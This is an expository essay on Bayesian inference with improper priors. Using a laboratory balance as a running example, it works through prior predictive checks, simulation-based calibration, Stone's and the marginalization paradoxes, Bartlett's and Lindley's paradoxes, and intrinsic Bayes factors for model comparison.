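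With the proper prior, the average of four balance readings has a prior predictive distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 + 1/4. The observed average of 1.0 is 0.9 standard deviations from 0, and 37 per cent of averages simulated from this distribution would be at least that far away. If the average were 5, it would be 4.5 standard deviations from 0, and the laboratory should doubt its prior, the assumed error variance or the readings themselves.

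A flat prior makes this check impossible because no values can be sampled from it. *Designing translational animal experiments by Bayesian MAP approaches* (2023) models animals that had undergone one of two operations or none, with flat priors on the effects of the operations. It therefore presents its 1,000 simulated data sets only for the group without an operation, which leaves the effects of the operations unchecked.

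How much this loss matters is debatable. Evans, in a *Comment* (2008) on a paper about checking hierarchical models, suggests that a prior is noninformative partly because no data could conflict with it. On this view, choosing an improper prior means asserting that no such conflict exists. That is reasonable for the balance's bias, since the flat density treats every reading alike. But Box's method checks the likelihood along with the prior, and an analyst with a flat prior still needs some way to check the likelihood.

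One way to check a model with an improper prior is to use part of the data to make the posterior proper, then compare the rest with the resulting forecast. The *Rejoinder* in the same 2008 discussion recommends this approach, which M. J. Bayarri and James Berger had developed. The laboratory's first reading, 0.2, gives a forecast for the average of the next three with mean 0.2 and variance 4/3. The actual average was 1.27, 0.9 standard deviations away, so the readings agree with each other. Four readings near 50 mg would also have passed this check.

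Another way is to compare the data with the posterior predictive distribution, which exists whenever the posterior is proper. *Conflict Diagnostics in Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2013) explains that statisticians proposed this for improper priors, but that it uses the data twice, to fit the model and to test it. The average of the four readings is an extreme example. Under the flat prior, the average of a simulated repeat of the experiment is normally distributed around the observed average. The probability that it exceeds the observed average is exactly 1/2 whatever the readings are, so the check can never fail. Other features of the data, such as the largest reading, make better tests. Statisticians can also correct these probabilities by simulating the whole procedure many times, but that again requires a proper prior.

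### Checking the software

Most Bayesian models today are too complicated for exact formulas, so analysts rely on programs that draw approximate samples from the posterior. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (Talts, Betancourt and colleagues, 2018) describes a test of such programs. The tester draws a parameter value from the prior, simulates data from it, has the program draw, say, 100 values from the posterior for those data, and counts how many are below the original value. If the program is correct, each count from 0 to 100 is equally likely, so the histogram of counts over many repetitions should be flat. A U-shaped histogram means the program's posteriors are too narrow.

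The test needs a prior that can be sampled, and the program must use that same prior. When Talts and colleagues simulated regression coefficients from a normal prior with standard deviation 10 but fitted the model with a prior standard deviation of 1, the histogram was U-shaped even though the program computed its answer correctly. An analyst therefore generally cannot simulate from a proper prior to test a program that uses an improper one. The balance's bias is an exception because intervals from the flat prior contain the true bias at the stated rate whatever the bias is, so the histogram of counts is flat wherever the simulated biases come from.

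Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior SBC*, start from the posterior given the observed data instead of the prior, because the usual test can miss errors that matter for the data at hand. They draw a parameter value from this posterior, simulate new data, fit the model again to the old and new data together, and compare the draws as before. In a model with 50 groups of observations, 500 simulations from the prior revealed no problem with either of two ways of programming the model, but simulations from the posterior showed that each way gave biased results for one of two data sets. The method also works with improper priors if the observed data make the first posterior proper. But it tests the program only near parameter values that the data support, so checking whether the program works in general still requires a proper prior.

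### A very wide proper prior

People usually fix this by replacing the flat prior with a proper one so wide that it looks flat, such as a normal distribution with standard deviation 100. The joint model is then a probability distribution, so a computer can simulate from it. The posterior hardly changes, so the fix seems harmless.

However, this prior on the balance's bias gives poor forecasts. It puts the probability that the first reading is below 5 mg at 0.52, almost entirely because it is centred at zero. A uniform prior from −1,000 to 2,000 mg looks just as vague but gives 0.34. Checks of the first prior against the data are also weak, since an average of 50 mg from the four readings would be only half a standard deviation from its centre. *Conflict Diagnostics in Directed Acyclic Graphs* notes that almost any data are plausible under such priors, so comparing the priors with the data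 is not very useful.

In other models, a wide prior gives ordinary data very little probability. Logistic regression models the log-odds of an event, log(p/(1 − p)), as a sum of effects, and the intercept is the log-odds when all the explanatory variables are zero. Event rates of 1 and 99 per cent correspond to log-odds of −4.6 and +4.6. If the intercept has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 100, it falls between these values with probability 0.037, so the prior gives about 96 per cent probability to event rates below 1 per cent or above 99 per cent. Even with a standard deviation of 10, the figure is 65 per cent.

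Suppose an inspector uses the wider prior for the proportion of faulty weights and plans to test 12. The prior predictive probability that all 12 are good or all 12 are faulty is 97.6 per cent. Three faulty weights in 12, an unremarkable result, has probability 0.0018. All the results at least as improbable have a combined probability of 1.1 per cent, so Box's check would reject the model at the usual 5 per cent level. Yet the posterior after three faulty weights in 12 is reasonable, with a mean of about 0.25, so an analyst who looked only at the posterior would not notice that the prior was absurd.

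Similarly, in *Robustness, model checking and latent Gaussian models*, one feature of the observed data was highly unlikely under the prior predictive distribution because the priors on secondary parameters did not represent the data. *Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values* (2026) concludes that the important distinction is between reasonable and unreasonable priors, and defines a reasonable prior as one that it makes sense to sample from. Its example of an unreasonable prior is a proper prior that other statisticians had used for hazard rates, including one that anybody would expect to be well below 0.5. The paper keeps the vague prior for fitting the model and uses a more realistic one for the simulations that calibrate the check. This keeps the check usable, but the analysis then uses two different joint distributions.

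An analyst needs some knowledge of the subject to choose a reasonable prior for an event rate. When modelling HIV prevalence in Kenya, Talts and colleagues gave the intercept a normal prior with mean −2.5 and standard deviation 1.5, because national rates around the world ran from 0.3 to 20 per cent. That prior has a median rate of 7.6 per cent, puts about three-quarters of its probability inside the worldwide range, and gives rates above 99 per cent a probability of about one in a million.

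This becomes harder when a model has many parameters, because priors that look sensible one at a time can be absurd together. Fazio, Scholz and Bürkner (2024), in *Generative Bayesian Modeling with Implicit Priors*, studied a regression with 13 explanatory variables whose coefficients had independent normal priors with standard deviation 0.5. The model's predictions were wrong by up to five orders of magnitude. With very diffuse priors, simulated values can exceed the largest number that standard computer arithmetic can represent. Their remedy is to update the prior on a few real or imagined observations before simulating. Five observations cut the largest errors in the regression to about two orders of magnitude. The method can start from an improper prior, as long as the analyst adds enough observations to make the posterior proper. They prefer to repeat the calculation with many different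 small data sets, so that the simulations do not depend too much on which observations are chosen.

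## When a posterior from an improper prior can be trusted

Savage accepted flat priors as approximations because, when the data are precise enough, a flat prior gives nearly the same posterior as a person's real prior, whatever its exact shape. He made this argument in a 1959 lecture that opens *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (Savage, Bartlett and colleagues, 1962). He called the argument "precise measurement" there and "stable estimation" in a 1963 paper with Ward Edwards and Harold Lindman.

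### Weighing a potato

In Savage's example, someone is about to weigh a potato on a balance whose random error has a standard deviation of 1 gram. They could not write down a prior density for the weight, but they know that the density varies by at most a few per cent within any 10-gram interval between 100 and 300 grams. They also know that the density is nowhere more than about 1,000 times m, its smallest value in that range. The balance then shows 174.3 grams.

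The posterior is proportional to the prior density times a normal curve centred at 174.3. Within 5 grams of the reading, the prior is nearly constant, so it hardly changes the shape of the curve. The area under the curve more than 5 grams away is only 0.0000006. Even if the prior density there were 1,000m, the product would have a mass of about 0.0006m, compared with at least m near the reading. The posterior is therefore close to the one a flat prior gives, which is normal with mean 174.3 and standard deviation 1. Normal priors with means of 150 and 200 grams, both with standard deviation 100, give posterior means of 174.298 and 174.303.

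Both conditions can fail. Suppose the person weighed a potato yesterday, got 170 grams, and is 95 per cent sure that this is the same one. Their prior now has a tall peak 4.3 grams from the new reading, so the second condition fails. If they would otherwise use the prior centred at 200 grams, then after the new reading they should be 93 per cent sure that it is the same potato. Assuming it is, they should estimate its weight at about 172 grams. If yesterday's result had been 174 grams, the peak would lie at the new reading and the first condition would fail.

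The laboratory's four readings do not meet the first condition either. They only narrow the bias to between about 0 and 2 milligrams, and over that range a normal prior with variance 1 falls to a seventh of its height. This is why the posterior mean was 0.8 with that prior and 1.0 with the flat one. After 100 readings with the same average, the two means would be 0.99 and 1.0.

Savage objected that Jeffreys, by taking the density to be literally constant, presented "a valuable approximation as an exact conclusion". Savage held that there is always a real, proper prior behind the approximation, so the analyst has to judge whether the conditions for the approximation hold for that prior instead of applying a rule mechanically.

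### Posteriors with infinite mass

An improper prior sometimes gives an improper posterior, as it did for the inspector who used the prior 1/(p(1 − p)) and found no faulty weights in 12. Replacing that prior with a proper one of nearly the same shape, Beta(a, a) with a small a, makes the posterior proper but not useful. The probability that the next weight is faulty becomes a/(12 + 2a), which is 0.08 per cent if a is 0.01 and 0.008 per cent if a is 0.001. The analyst's arbitrary choice of a therefore determines the answer.

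Savage mentioned the similar problem of judging a danger from a perfect safety record. He thought that precise measurement fails there but that one can still obtain useful inequalities. For the 12 good weights, anyone whose prior density for the proportion p never rises as p increases must give a probability of at most 5 per cent to p being above 0.21. This bound is informative, though weaker than a full posterior.

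Improper posteriors are harder to notice in hierarchical models, in which the parameters themselves follow a distribution with unknown parameters. Suppose the laboratory owns nine balances and takes one reading with each. The random error has variance 1, and the nine biases are normally distributed with an unknown mean and an unknown standard deviation τ. Kass and Wasserman warn that the posterior in this model is improper if the prior is flat on the mean and 1/τ on the standard deviation, even though 1/σ works well as a prior for the standard deviation σ of the random error. Readings that differ rule out values of σ near zero, but not values of τ near zero, because random error alone could have made the nine readings differ, so the prior's infinite mass near τ = 0 remains in the posterior.

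James Hobert and George Casella showed in 1996 that a Gibbs sampler can run without visible trouble on an improper posterior. A Gibbs sampler is a common method for Bayesian computation that draws each unknown in turn from its distribution given the current values of the others. In this model each of those distributions is proper, so each step runs normally.

How much harm this does depends on the data. If the nine readings have a variance of 10, ten times what random error would produce, the posterior mass for τ between 10⁻³⁰⁰ and 0.1 mg is about two billionths of the mass above 0.1 mg, so a sampler will almost never visit that range. Cutting off the prior below 0.001 mg or below 0.000001 mg gives the same posterior median for τ, 3.1 mg. Kass and Wasserman call this kind of improper posterior "a mere technicality". But if the readings have a variance of 1, the posterior median is 0.03 mg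 with the higher cut-off and 0.001 mg with the lower one.

Jeffreys's general rule avoids the problem in this model if the analyst first averages over the nine biases and then applies the rule to the resulting distribution of the readings. The prior density for τ then goes to zero as τ goes to zero, and the posterior is proper. Kass and Wasserman add that this does not work in every model and that nobody had found simple general conditions under which it does.

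### One more toss of a die

A posterior can be proper for every possible data set and still be badly wrong. Mervyn Stone published the best-known example in 1976. Someone repeatedly tosses a four-sided die marked N, S, E and W, adding each letter to the end of a record. N and S cancel when adjacent, as do E and W, so tossing S when the record ends in N removes the N. The resulting path is θ, and one more toss turns θ into x. A statistician sees only x and wants to know whether the last toss lengthened or shortened the path.

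For any nonempty θ, three of the four faces lengthen the path, so the probability of lengthening is 3/4. If x is NN, the earlier path θ was N, NNN, NNE or NNW. Each of these turns into NN with probability 1/4, so a flat prior, which gives every path the same weight, gives each a posterior probability of 1/4. Only N became longer, so the posterior probability of lengthening is 1/4. The same reasoning applies to every nonempty x.

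Anyone who trusted this posterior would pay up to $75 for a ticket that pays $100 if the last toss shortened the path. But for any non-empty path θ, the last toss shortens it a quarter of the time, so a buyer who pays $75 loses an average of $50 per ticket.

Druilhet, in *On the Flatland paradox and limiting arguments*, traces the conflict to what a flat prior on paths implies about their length. Each extra letter triples the number of paths, so when x has length k, the flat prior gives nine times as much weight to θ having length k + 1 as to its having length k − 1. The likelihood favours k − 1 by 3 to 1, so the posterior odds for lengthening are 3/9, or 1 to 3. Druilhet instead proposes a prior that is flat over lengths and divides the weight for each length equally among its paths. This prior is also improper, but it gives lengthening a posterior probability of 3/4 when x has at least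 two letters, which removes the conflict.

The physicist Edwin Jaynes objected that the flat prior does not describe what the statistician knows about the die. As Jaynes (1994), in *Paradoxes of Probability Theory*, points out, 40 tosses can produce a particular path of length 20 in about 10¹⁴ ways, and a particular path of length 40 in only one. If the number of tosses n and the final length y are both known, the probability that the last toss shortened the path is very nearly

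(n − y) / (2(n − 1)).

With 41 tosses and a final length of 21, a typical result, this is 1/4, which agrees with the simple argument. Druilhet thinks there is no need to bring in n, because the conflict remains even if no letters can cancel before the last toss. The number of tosses is then the length of θ, and the flat prior still favours long paths.

### Two statisticians and one ratio

The marginalization paradox is a disagreement between two ways of calculating the same posterior. Dawid and Stone discovered it in 1972, and explored it with Zidek a year later. Stone, Dawid and Zidek, in *Paradox, simple inconsistency, or serious pathology?*, return to one of the simplest cases. An uncalibrated instrument gives two positive readings, x and y, in unknown units. Each has an exponential distribution. The mean of y is 1/φ and the mean of x is 1/(θφ), so φ depends on the units and θ is the ratio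 of the two means. The joint density is

p(x, y | θ, φ) = θφ² exp(−φ(θx + y)).

Suppose that θ is either 1 or 4, with equal prior probabilities, and that φ has a flat prior on the positive numbers. Two statisticians, Ruth and Tom, want the posterior for θ. Ruth uses both readings. Averaging the joint density over φ gives 2θ/(θx + y)³, and with z = y/x this is proportional to

θ/(θ + z)³.

Her posterior therefore depends on the data only through the ratio z. Tom is told only z. Its density does not involve φ, so he needs no prior for φ at all:

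p(z | θ) = θ/(θ + z)².

If z is 2, Ruth compares 1/27 with 4/216 and gives θ = 4 a probability of 1/3. Tom compares 1/9 with 4/36 and gives θ = 4 a probability of 1/2. They used the same prior for θ, and both answers depend on the data only through z. Changing that prior cannot make them agree, because Ruth's odds on θ = 4 are always Tom's odds times (1 + z)/(4 + z), which changes with z.

Ruth and Tom could not disagree in this way if the prior for φ were proper. With a proper prior, if Ruth's posterior depended only on z, averaging it over x would leave it unchanged, and the average would have to be Tom's posterior.

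Tom's probabilities are right in the long run. If θ is 4 in half of a long series of experiments, his probabilities for θ = 4 average 0.50 and Ruth's average 0.37, in any units. Stone and his co-authors offer to make many bets against anyone who uses Ruth's posterior.

Jaynes took Ruth's side. He argued that the two statisticians have different information, since Ruth has a prior for φ and Tom ignores φ. With a proper prior for φ, the size of x is informative about θ, so Ruth's posterior depends on x as well as z and need not match Tom's. Jaynes also noted that in this example a prior of the form φ⁻ᵏ changes the power in Ruth's posterior from 3 to 3 − k, and that she agrees with Tom only under 1/φ. He took this as confirmation that 1/φ, Jeffreys's prior, is the truly uninformative one for a scale. This is a good argument for 1/φ, but it does not justify the flat prior.

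Wallstrom, in *The marginalization paradox does not imply inconsistency for improper priors*, rejects Ruth's reasoning instead. To get from a posterior given x and z to one given z alone, she has to average over x. Under the flat prior, the total mass over x is infinite, and she cancels that infinite factor from the numerator and denominator of a fraction. Dropping x when it does not affect the answer is valid for probability distributions, but her joint distribution is not one. Wallstrom concludes that the paradox does not prove every use of improper priors inconsistent. This is a fair answer to the general charge, but it does not help an analyst who has already calculated Ruth's posterior in the ordinary way and wants to know whether to believe it.

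### Two kinds of limit

Jaynes and his opponents agreed that an improper prior makes sense only as a stand-in for a sequence of proper ones. As Wallstrom (2007), in *The Marginalization Paradox and the Formal Bayes' Law*, explains, they disagreed about how to take the limit. Jeffreys and Jaynes hold the data fixed and make the prior wider and wider. This is a pointwise limit, and it nearly always gives the posterior that Bayes' theorem gives formally. Stone lets the data change with the prior. Let πₙ be a proper prior, πₙ(θ | x) its posterior and mₙ(x) its prior predictive distribution. Stone calls π(θ | x) a probability limit if

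∫ [ ∫ |πₙ(θ | x) − π(θ | x)| dθ ] mₙ(x) dx → 0.

In words, the approximation has to be good on average over the data that a person holding πₙ would expect to see.

The flat prior on the balance's bias passes both tests. With a normal prior of mean 0 and variance K, the posterior mean after one reading y differs from the flat-prior mean by y/(K + 1). Under this normal prior, readings are typically about √K in size, so the difference is about 1/√K and vanishes as K grows.

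Stone illustrates how the limits can differ with the prior exp(aθ) for the mean θ of a normal reading x with variance 1. Bayes' theorem gives a posterior centred at x + a. Normal priors with mean an and variance n approach exp(aθ) in shape as n grows, and for any fixed x their posteriors converge to that posterior. But if a is 1 and n is 10,000, under the prior the reading should be within a few hundred of 10,000. A reading of 10,050 then gives a posterior mean of 10,049.995, close to x rather than to x + a, which is 10,051, and the probability limit is centred at x.

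Ruth's posterior fails for the same reason. Give φ an exponential prior with rate λ, which looks flatter as λ shrinks. Her posterior becomes proportional to

θ/(λ/x + θ + z)³.

For a fixed x, the term λ/x goes to zero as λ does. But under this prior φ is typically about 1/λ, so x is typically about as small as λ, and λ/x does not go to zero for data typical under the prior. Proper priors close to 1/φ, however, do have Tom's posterior as their probability limit.

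In the die example, the natural proper priors are uniform over all paths up to some length M. Druilhet calculates that x then has length M or M + 1 with probability about 2/3, in which case the last toss certainly lengthened the path. For most other values of x, the probability that it did is 1/4, as under the flat prior. The average is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/4 = 3/4, so there is no contradiction, but the flat posterior is badly wrong about two-thirds of the time, however large M is. The edge of the range never becomes negligible because about two-thirds of all paths up to length M have exactly length M, whereas the ends of a long interval on a line are a tiny part of it.

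This difference is the rough meaning of a technical condition called amenability. Stone proved that in problems with a symmetry, the formal posterior can be a probability limit only if the prior is the right Haar prior and the symmetry group is amenable. The group of shifts and changes of scale is amenable, which covers the balance's bias and random error. The flat prior on paths is a right Haar prior, but its group is not amenable. Wallstrom had shown that probability limits never lead to the marginalization paradox, but he also found strong signs that they do not exist for most of the problems in which the paradox arises, including much of the analysis of several correlated variables. He therefore still considered the paradox "a serious challenge to objective Bayes".

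### Uniform distributions with a total of 1

A flat prior can also be interpreted as a finitely additive distribution, which Savage's axioms allow. Its total mass is 1, so there are no infinite factors to cancel. William Sudderth proved in 1980 that the marginalization paradox cannot occur under this interpretation. Savage knew that such distributions exist on the whole line, but objected that they don't represent anyone's opinion, especially about the weight of a potato, which must be positive.

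The drawback is a property called non-conglomerability. Ordinarily, the probability of an event is an average of its conditional probabilities, so it lies between the smallest and the largest of them. If the distribution is only finitely additive, it can lie outside that range. Let i and j be two positive integers, chosen independently from a uniform distribution of this kind, and consider the event that i is less than j. Given any value of i, the event has probability 1 because only finitely many values of j are too small, but given any value of j, it has probability 0 because only finitely many values of i are small enough.

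Suppose someone considers the event equally likely to happen or not, so they will accept $50 for a ticket that pays $100 if it happens. Whatever i they then learn, they will pay $100 to buy the ticket back, for a certain loss of $50. In Stone's example, the two partitions are the possible values of θ and the possible values of x. Lengthening has probability 3/4 given nearly every θ and 1/4 given nearly every x, so its overall probability cannot equal both.

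Jaynes considered all of this a mistake about the order of operations. If i runs up to M and j up to N, with both large and M no larger than N, the event has probability about 1 − M/(2N). This depends on the ratio M/N, which is undefined if one starts with infinite sets. He advised calculating with finite sets and then taking the limit.

David Heath and Sudderth proposed an intermediate condition called coherence. A set of posteriors is coherent if no finite collection of bets against it has an expected profit above some fixed positive amount for every θ. Kass and Wasserman explain that this is essentially Stone's average condition, with finitely additive priors allowed in the approximating sequence. Coherence rules out conflicts between conditioning on θ and conditioning on x, but not conflicts in other partitions, and any distribution that is finitely but not countably additive has a conflict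 in some partition. Some standard methods are also incoherent, including the right Haar prior for comparing the means of several groups on several variables at once.

### Whether impropriety is the cause

Coherence does not guarantee a sensible answer either. Suppose the laboratory takes one reading with each of 100 balances, puts a flat prior on every bias, and wants to estimate the sum of the squared biases. The posterior is coherent in Heath and Sudderth's sense. If the squared readings add up to Y, the posterior mean of the sum is Y + 100, whereas the standard unbiased estimate is Y − 100. If no balance has any bias, Y will be about 100, so the posterior mean will be about 200 when the true sum is 0. Each flat prior is harmless for its own balance, but together the 100 priors amount to near certainty that the biases are widely scattered.

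A wide proper prior hardly changes this. If each bias has a normal prior with standard deviation 10, the posterior mean of the sum is 197. Kass and Wasserman conclude from such cases that a badly behaved posterior is a sign that the problem is hard, and that diffuse proper priors are likely to cause similar difficulties. In their view, impropriety is not the important source of trouble in practice. The nine balances fit this view, since cutting off the prior for τ made the posterior proper but left the answer just as arbitrary.

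Their view also partly fits Ruth's case. If φ has an exponential prior with rate 0.000001, and x is 3 and y is 6, her probability for θ = 4 is still 1/3. But under this prior, the probability that x is 3 or more is about one in five million, so a prior predictive check would have shown her that something was wrong. She could not have run this check with the flat prior.

Kass and Wasserman recommend rule-based priors mainly for large samples, where the likelihood has a sharp peak and the choice of rule makes little difference. This is close to Savage's position on the potato. They consider the biggest open problem to be determining whether the data dominate in a particular case. Comparing the results of two rules is easy, but it may reveal more about the rules than about the data. The usual methods for measuring sensitivity to the prior do not work either. One mixes the prior with a small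 share of any other distribution and finds the range of the resulting posterior means, but for a flat prior on a normal mean that range is always infinite. They conclude that the only completely reliable way to learn how much an informative prior would change the answer is to use one.

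## Why improper priors leave model comparison undefined, and the repairs

A large sample makes a flat prior safe for many estimates, but not for choosing between models. Suppose the laboratory keeps weighing its reference weight until it has 100 readings, which average 0.3 mg above the true mass. This difference has a standard error of 0.1 mg, so it is z = 3 standard errors from zero. The laboratory again compares M₀, under which the bias is exactly zero, with M₁, under which the bias is unknown.

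### A constant that does not cancel

Under M₁, let the bias have the flat prior p(θ) = c. The constant cancels in the posterior, which is normal with mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.1 for every c. But M₀ has no parameter, so its marginal likelihood contains no constant that could cancel the c in the marginal likelihood of M₁. The ratio of the two is

Bayes factor for a bias = c √(2π/n) exp(z²/2) = 22.6c.

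The flat prior does not determine c. If the laboratory sets c = 1 and measures the bias in milligrams, the readings favour a bias by 22.6 to 1. With c = 1 and grams instead, the density is 0.001 per milligram, and the same readings favour no bias by 44 to 1.

When two models each have improper priors on parameters that the other lacks, the Bayes factor contains the ratio of two arbitrary constants. Berger and Pericchi (2001), in *Objective Bayesian Methods for Model Selection*, warn that setting this ratio to 1 can be a bad idea if the models have different numbers of parameters. Jeffreys avoided the problem in practice by giving the parameter under test a proper prior, but according to Robert and colleagues, he never clearly identifies the arbitrary constant as a difficulty in his book.

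### Bartlett's paradox

A very wide proper prior, the usual substitute for a flat one, has no arbitrary constant, but the odds then depend on its width. Let the bias under M₁ be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation τ. Only the average of the readings matters for the comparison, because once the average is known, the readings have the same distribution under both models. The average is normal with mean 0 and variance 1/n under M₀, and with mean 0 and variance τ² + 1/n under M₁. The ratio of the two densities at the observed average is

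Bayes factor for a bias = (1 + nτ²)^(−1/2) exp[(z²/2) × nτ²/(1 + nτ²)].

For the 100 readings, this gives:

| τ (mg) | Posterior mean of the bias under M₁ | Bayes factor for a bias | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.150 | 6.7 | 6.7 to 1 for a bias |
| 1 | 0.297 | 8.6 | 8.6 to 1 for a bias |
| 10 | 0.300 | 0.90 | about even |
| 100 | 0.300 | 0.090 | 11 to 1 for zero |
| 1,000 | 0.300 | 0.0090 | 111 to 1 for zero |

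As τ increases from 1, the estimate hardly changes, but the odds move from 8.6 to 1 for a bias to 111 to 1 against one. When τ is large, the formula is close to exp(z²/2)/(τ√n), which goes to zero as τ grows, whatever the readings. Sosa and colleagues call this Bartlett's paradox, after the statistician Maurice Bartlett, who raised the problem in 1957. The odds for a bias are highest at τ = 0.28, where they reach 18 to 1.

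The calculation is correct, and the result is less strange if we read the marginal likelihood as a forecast. With τ = 1,000, the prior gives a probability of only 0.0008 to an average within 1 mg of zero. An observed average of 0.3 therefore fits the forecast of the model with a bias poorly, even though it is three standard errors from the M₀ prediction. Robert (2013), in *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox*, sees "a deep coherence" here, since someone who is completely undecided about the size of the bias has no good reason to choose the model that contains it. But the analyst never believed in biases of hundreds of milligrams, and chose 1,000 only to seem neutral. Berger and Pericchi conclude that one should never use an arbitrary vague proper prior to choose between models.

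### Lindley's paradox and larger samples

In the formula, the sample size and the width of the prior appear only in the product nτ². At a fixed z, taking 100 times as many readings has the same effect as making the prior ten times wider. Dennis Lindley described the effect of a growing sample in 1957. For example, if τ is 1, the prior odds are even and 16,818 readings give z = 1.96, a conventional significance test rejects a bias of zero at the 5 per cent level, but the posterior probability that the bias is exactly zero is 95 per cent.

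Cousins (2013) recounts in *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* that Lindley had left out the length of the interval over which he spread the prior. Bartlett pointed out that this length belongs in the Bayes factor and makes the posterior probability that the parameter is zero "much more arbitrary". Two Bayesians who chose different interval lengths could reach opposite conclusions from Lindley's data.

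Robert objects that z does not stay fixed as a real experiment grows. If the bias is zero, z keeps varying around zero. If it is not, z grows in proportion to √n, and exp(z²/2) eventually outweighs the effect of any fixed τ. If the laboratory continues to 400 readings and the average is still 0.3, z is 6, and the Bayes factor for a bias is 3.1 million at τ = 1 and 3,300 at τ = 1,000. Both values are decisive, but they still differ by a factor of almost 1,000, as they did after 100 readings. More data can make the disagreement unimportant without making it smaller, but it still matters when the evidence is moderate. If the average stays at 0.3, the Bayes factor begins to favour a bias after about 43 readings at τ = 1 and about 214 at τ = 1,000.

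Savage's argument about the potato does not help here, because it concerns only how the prior density varies near the reading, not how high it is. The marginal likelihood does depend on the height. It is approximately

p(θ̂) × √(2π/n) × (the likelihood at θ̂),

where θ̂ is the best estimate and p(θ̂) is the height of the prior there. The height cancels in the posterior, because it multiplies every nearby value of θ equally, but M₀ has no matching factor that would cancel it in the Bayes factor. Cousins notes that this surprises people who are used to Bayesian estimation, in which the influence of the prior usually fades.

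A differently shaped prior can reduce the problem. *Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox* (2020) studies a scale-invariant prior, whose density for a mean θ is proportional to 1/|θ|. At a fixed z, the resulting Bayes factor does not depend on n, so Lindley's paradox disappears, but the arbitrary constant remains. Restricting |θ| to lie between a and b makes the prior proper and fixes the constant, which then depends on log(b/a). Raising b from 1,000a to 1,000,000a only halves the Bayes factor if the data support values well inside the range. The analyst still has to choose a and b, but the result is much less sensitive to that choice.

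### Parameters that both models share

Now suppose that σ, the standard deviation of the balance's random error, is also unknown. Both models contain σ, so if its prior is c/σ in each, with the same c, the constant cancels from the Bayes factor. Jeffreys built his tests this way, using improper priors only for parameters common to the models and giving the bias a Cauchy prior centred at zero with scale σ.

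The constants cancel only if they are equal, and a parameter with the same symbol in both models may not have the same meaning. Berger and Pericchi give the example of predicting a car's fuel consumption either from its weight alone or from its weight and engine size. Heavy cars tend to have large engines, so the coefficient for weight is larger when engine size is left out. An expert might centre its prior at 0.8 in the weight-only model and at 0.5 in the model with both variables. The error variance also differs, because the model with fewer variables leaves more variation unexplained.

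Jeffreys's criterion for a common parameter was orthogonality. Two parameters are orthogonal if the entry linking them in the Fisher information matrix is zero, which means roughly that, in a large sample, learning about one does not change what we know about the other. Bayarri (2012), in *Conventional Model Selection Priors*, applies this to the straight line y = α + βx plus error. The entry linking α and β is proportional to the sum of the x values, so the two are generally not orthogonal. In the model with a slope, α is the expected outcome at x = 0, whereas in the model without one it is the expected outcome at every x. If we instead write the line as γ + β(x − x̄), the linking entry becomes zero, and γ is the expected outcome at the average x in both models. Analysts then usually give γ and σ the same improper prior in both models, and β a proper one.

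This practice works well in regression, but the argument for it is weak. Bayarri quotes a 1996 paper in which Berger and Pericchi call the general claim for orthogonality "a belief in the statistical folklore". They add that orthogonal parameters are often hard to find and usually have no intuitive meaning. Robert says that using the same constant in both models conveniently removes the main obstacle but has no mathematical or statistical justification.

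A better argument combines symmetry with a requirement called predictive matching, which says that a sample too small to distinguish the models should give a Bayes factor of 1. Bayarri, Berger and colleagues (2012), in *Criteria for Bayesian Model Choice with Application to Variable Selection*, illustrate it with two models that have an unknown centre and an unknown spread but different shapes, such as a normal and a Cauchy distribution. Two readings are only enough to locate the centre and the spread, so they should say nothing about the shape. With the right Haar prior, 1/σ, and the same constant in both models, the marginal likelihood of two different readings is

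1/(2|y₁ − y₂|),

whatever the shape. For the laboratory's first two readings, 0.2 and 1.4, it is 0.417 under both models. Any other ratio of constants would make two readings count as evidence about the shape.

The test for a bias with σ unknown works in the same way. A single reading y has marginal likelihood 1/(2|y|) under M₀, and the same under M₁ if the prior on the bias is proper, symmetric around zero and scaled by σ, as Jeffreys's Cauchy prior is. Bayarri and colleagues show that the argument holds without orthogonality as long as the priors on the model-specific parameters preserve the symmetry. They also prove that proper priors approximating the right Haar prior give Bayes factors that converge to the one calculated directly from it. The Bayes factor therefore approaches a stable value as the prior on a common parameter widens, but goes to zero as the prior on a model-specific parameter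 widens.

### Using a reading to train the prior

The constant for a model-specific parameter needs a different solution. In 1982, David Spiegelhalter and Adrian Smith proposed setting it with an imaginary sample, the smallest possible and the one most favourable to M₀. In the balance example with σ = 1, this is a single reading of exactly zero. Requiring this reading to give a Bayes factor of 1 means c√(2π) = 1, so c is 0.40 and the Bayes factor for the 100 real readings is 22.6 × 0.40 = 9.0. The prior is still improper, but its scale is no longer arbitrary.

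In 1996 Berger and Pericchi proposed using real readings instead. A training sample is a part of the data that turns the improper prior into a proper posterior, which then serves as the prior for the rest of the data. It is minimal if no smaller part of it would do. When σ is known, one reading is enough. If the training reading is x, the prior for the bias becomes normal with mean x and variance 1, and the other 99 readings give an ordinary Bayes factor. This equals the flat-prior Bayes factor for all the readings divided by the one for x alone:

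c√(2π/n) exp(z²/2) ÷ [c√(2π) exp(x²/2)] = n^(−1/2) exp(z²/2) × exp(−x²/2).

The arbitrary constant cancels, and no reading is used for both training and comparison. But the Bayes factor depends on which reading is used for training. For the 100 readings, the Bayes factor in favour of a bias is 9.0 × exp(−x²/2), where x is the training reading. This is 8.6 if x is 0.3 but only 0.4 if x is 2.5, because an extreme training reading gives the model with a bias a badly placed prior. For the original four readings, training on 0.2, 1.4, 0.7 or 1.7 gives 3.6, 1.4, 2.9 or 0.9 respectively, so the evidence can point to a bias or away from one depending on which reading is used.

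The intrinsic Bayes factor averages over all the minimal training samples. The arithmetic version takes the mean, which is 2.2 for the four readings. For 100 readings spread like a normal distribution with mean 0.3 and variance 1, the mean of exp(−x²/2) is 0.69 and the result is 6.2. The median version gives 2.1 for the four readings and 7.0 for the 100.

Averaging again uses the data twice, since every reading now trains the prior once and tests it in all the other comparisons. Berger and Pericchi defend this by checking whether the result is close to a Bayes factor from some sensible proper prior, which they call an intrinsic prior. As the sample grows, the arithmetic version approaches the Bayes factor from a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 2. For the 100 readings, both give 6.2. For the four readings, the normal prior gives 2.0 and the arithmetic version gives 2.2, so the match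 is already fair in a tiny sample. The prior that corresponds to the median version does not have a total mass of exactly 1, but Berger and Pericchi regard the resulting bias as too small to matter in most applications.

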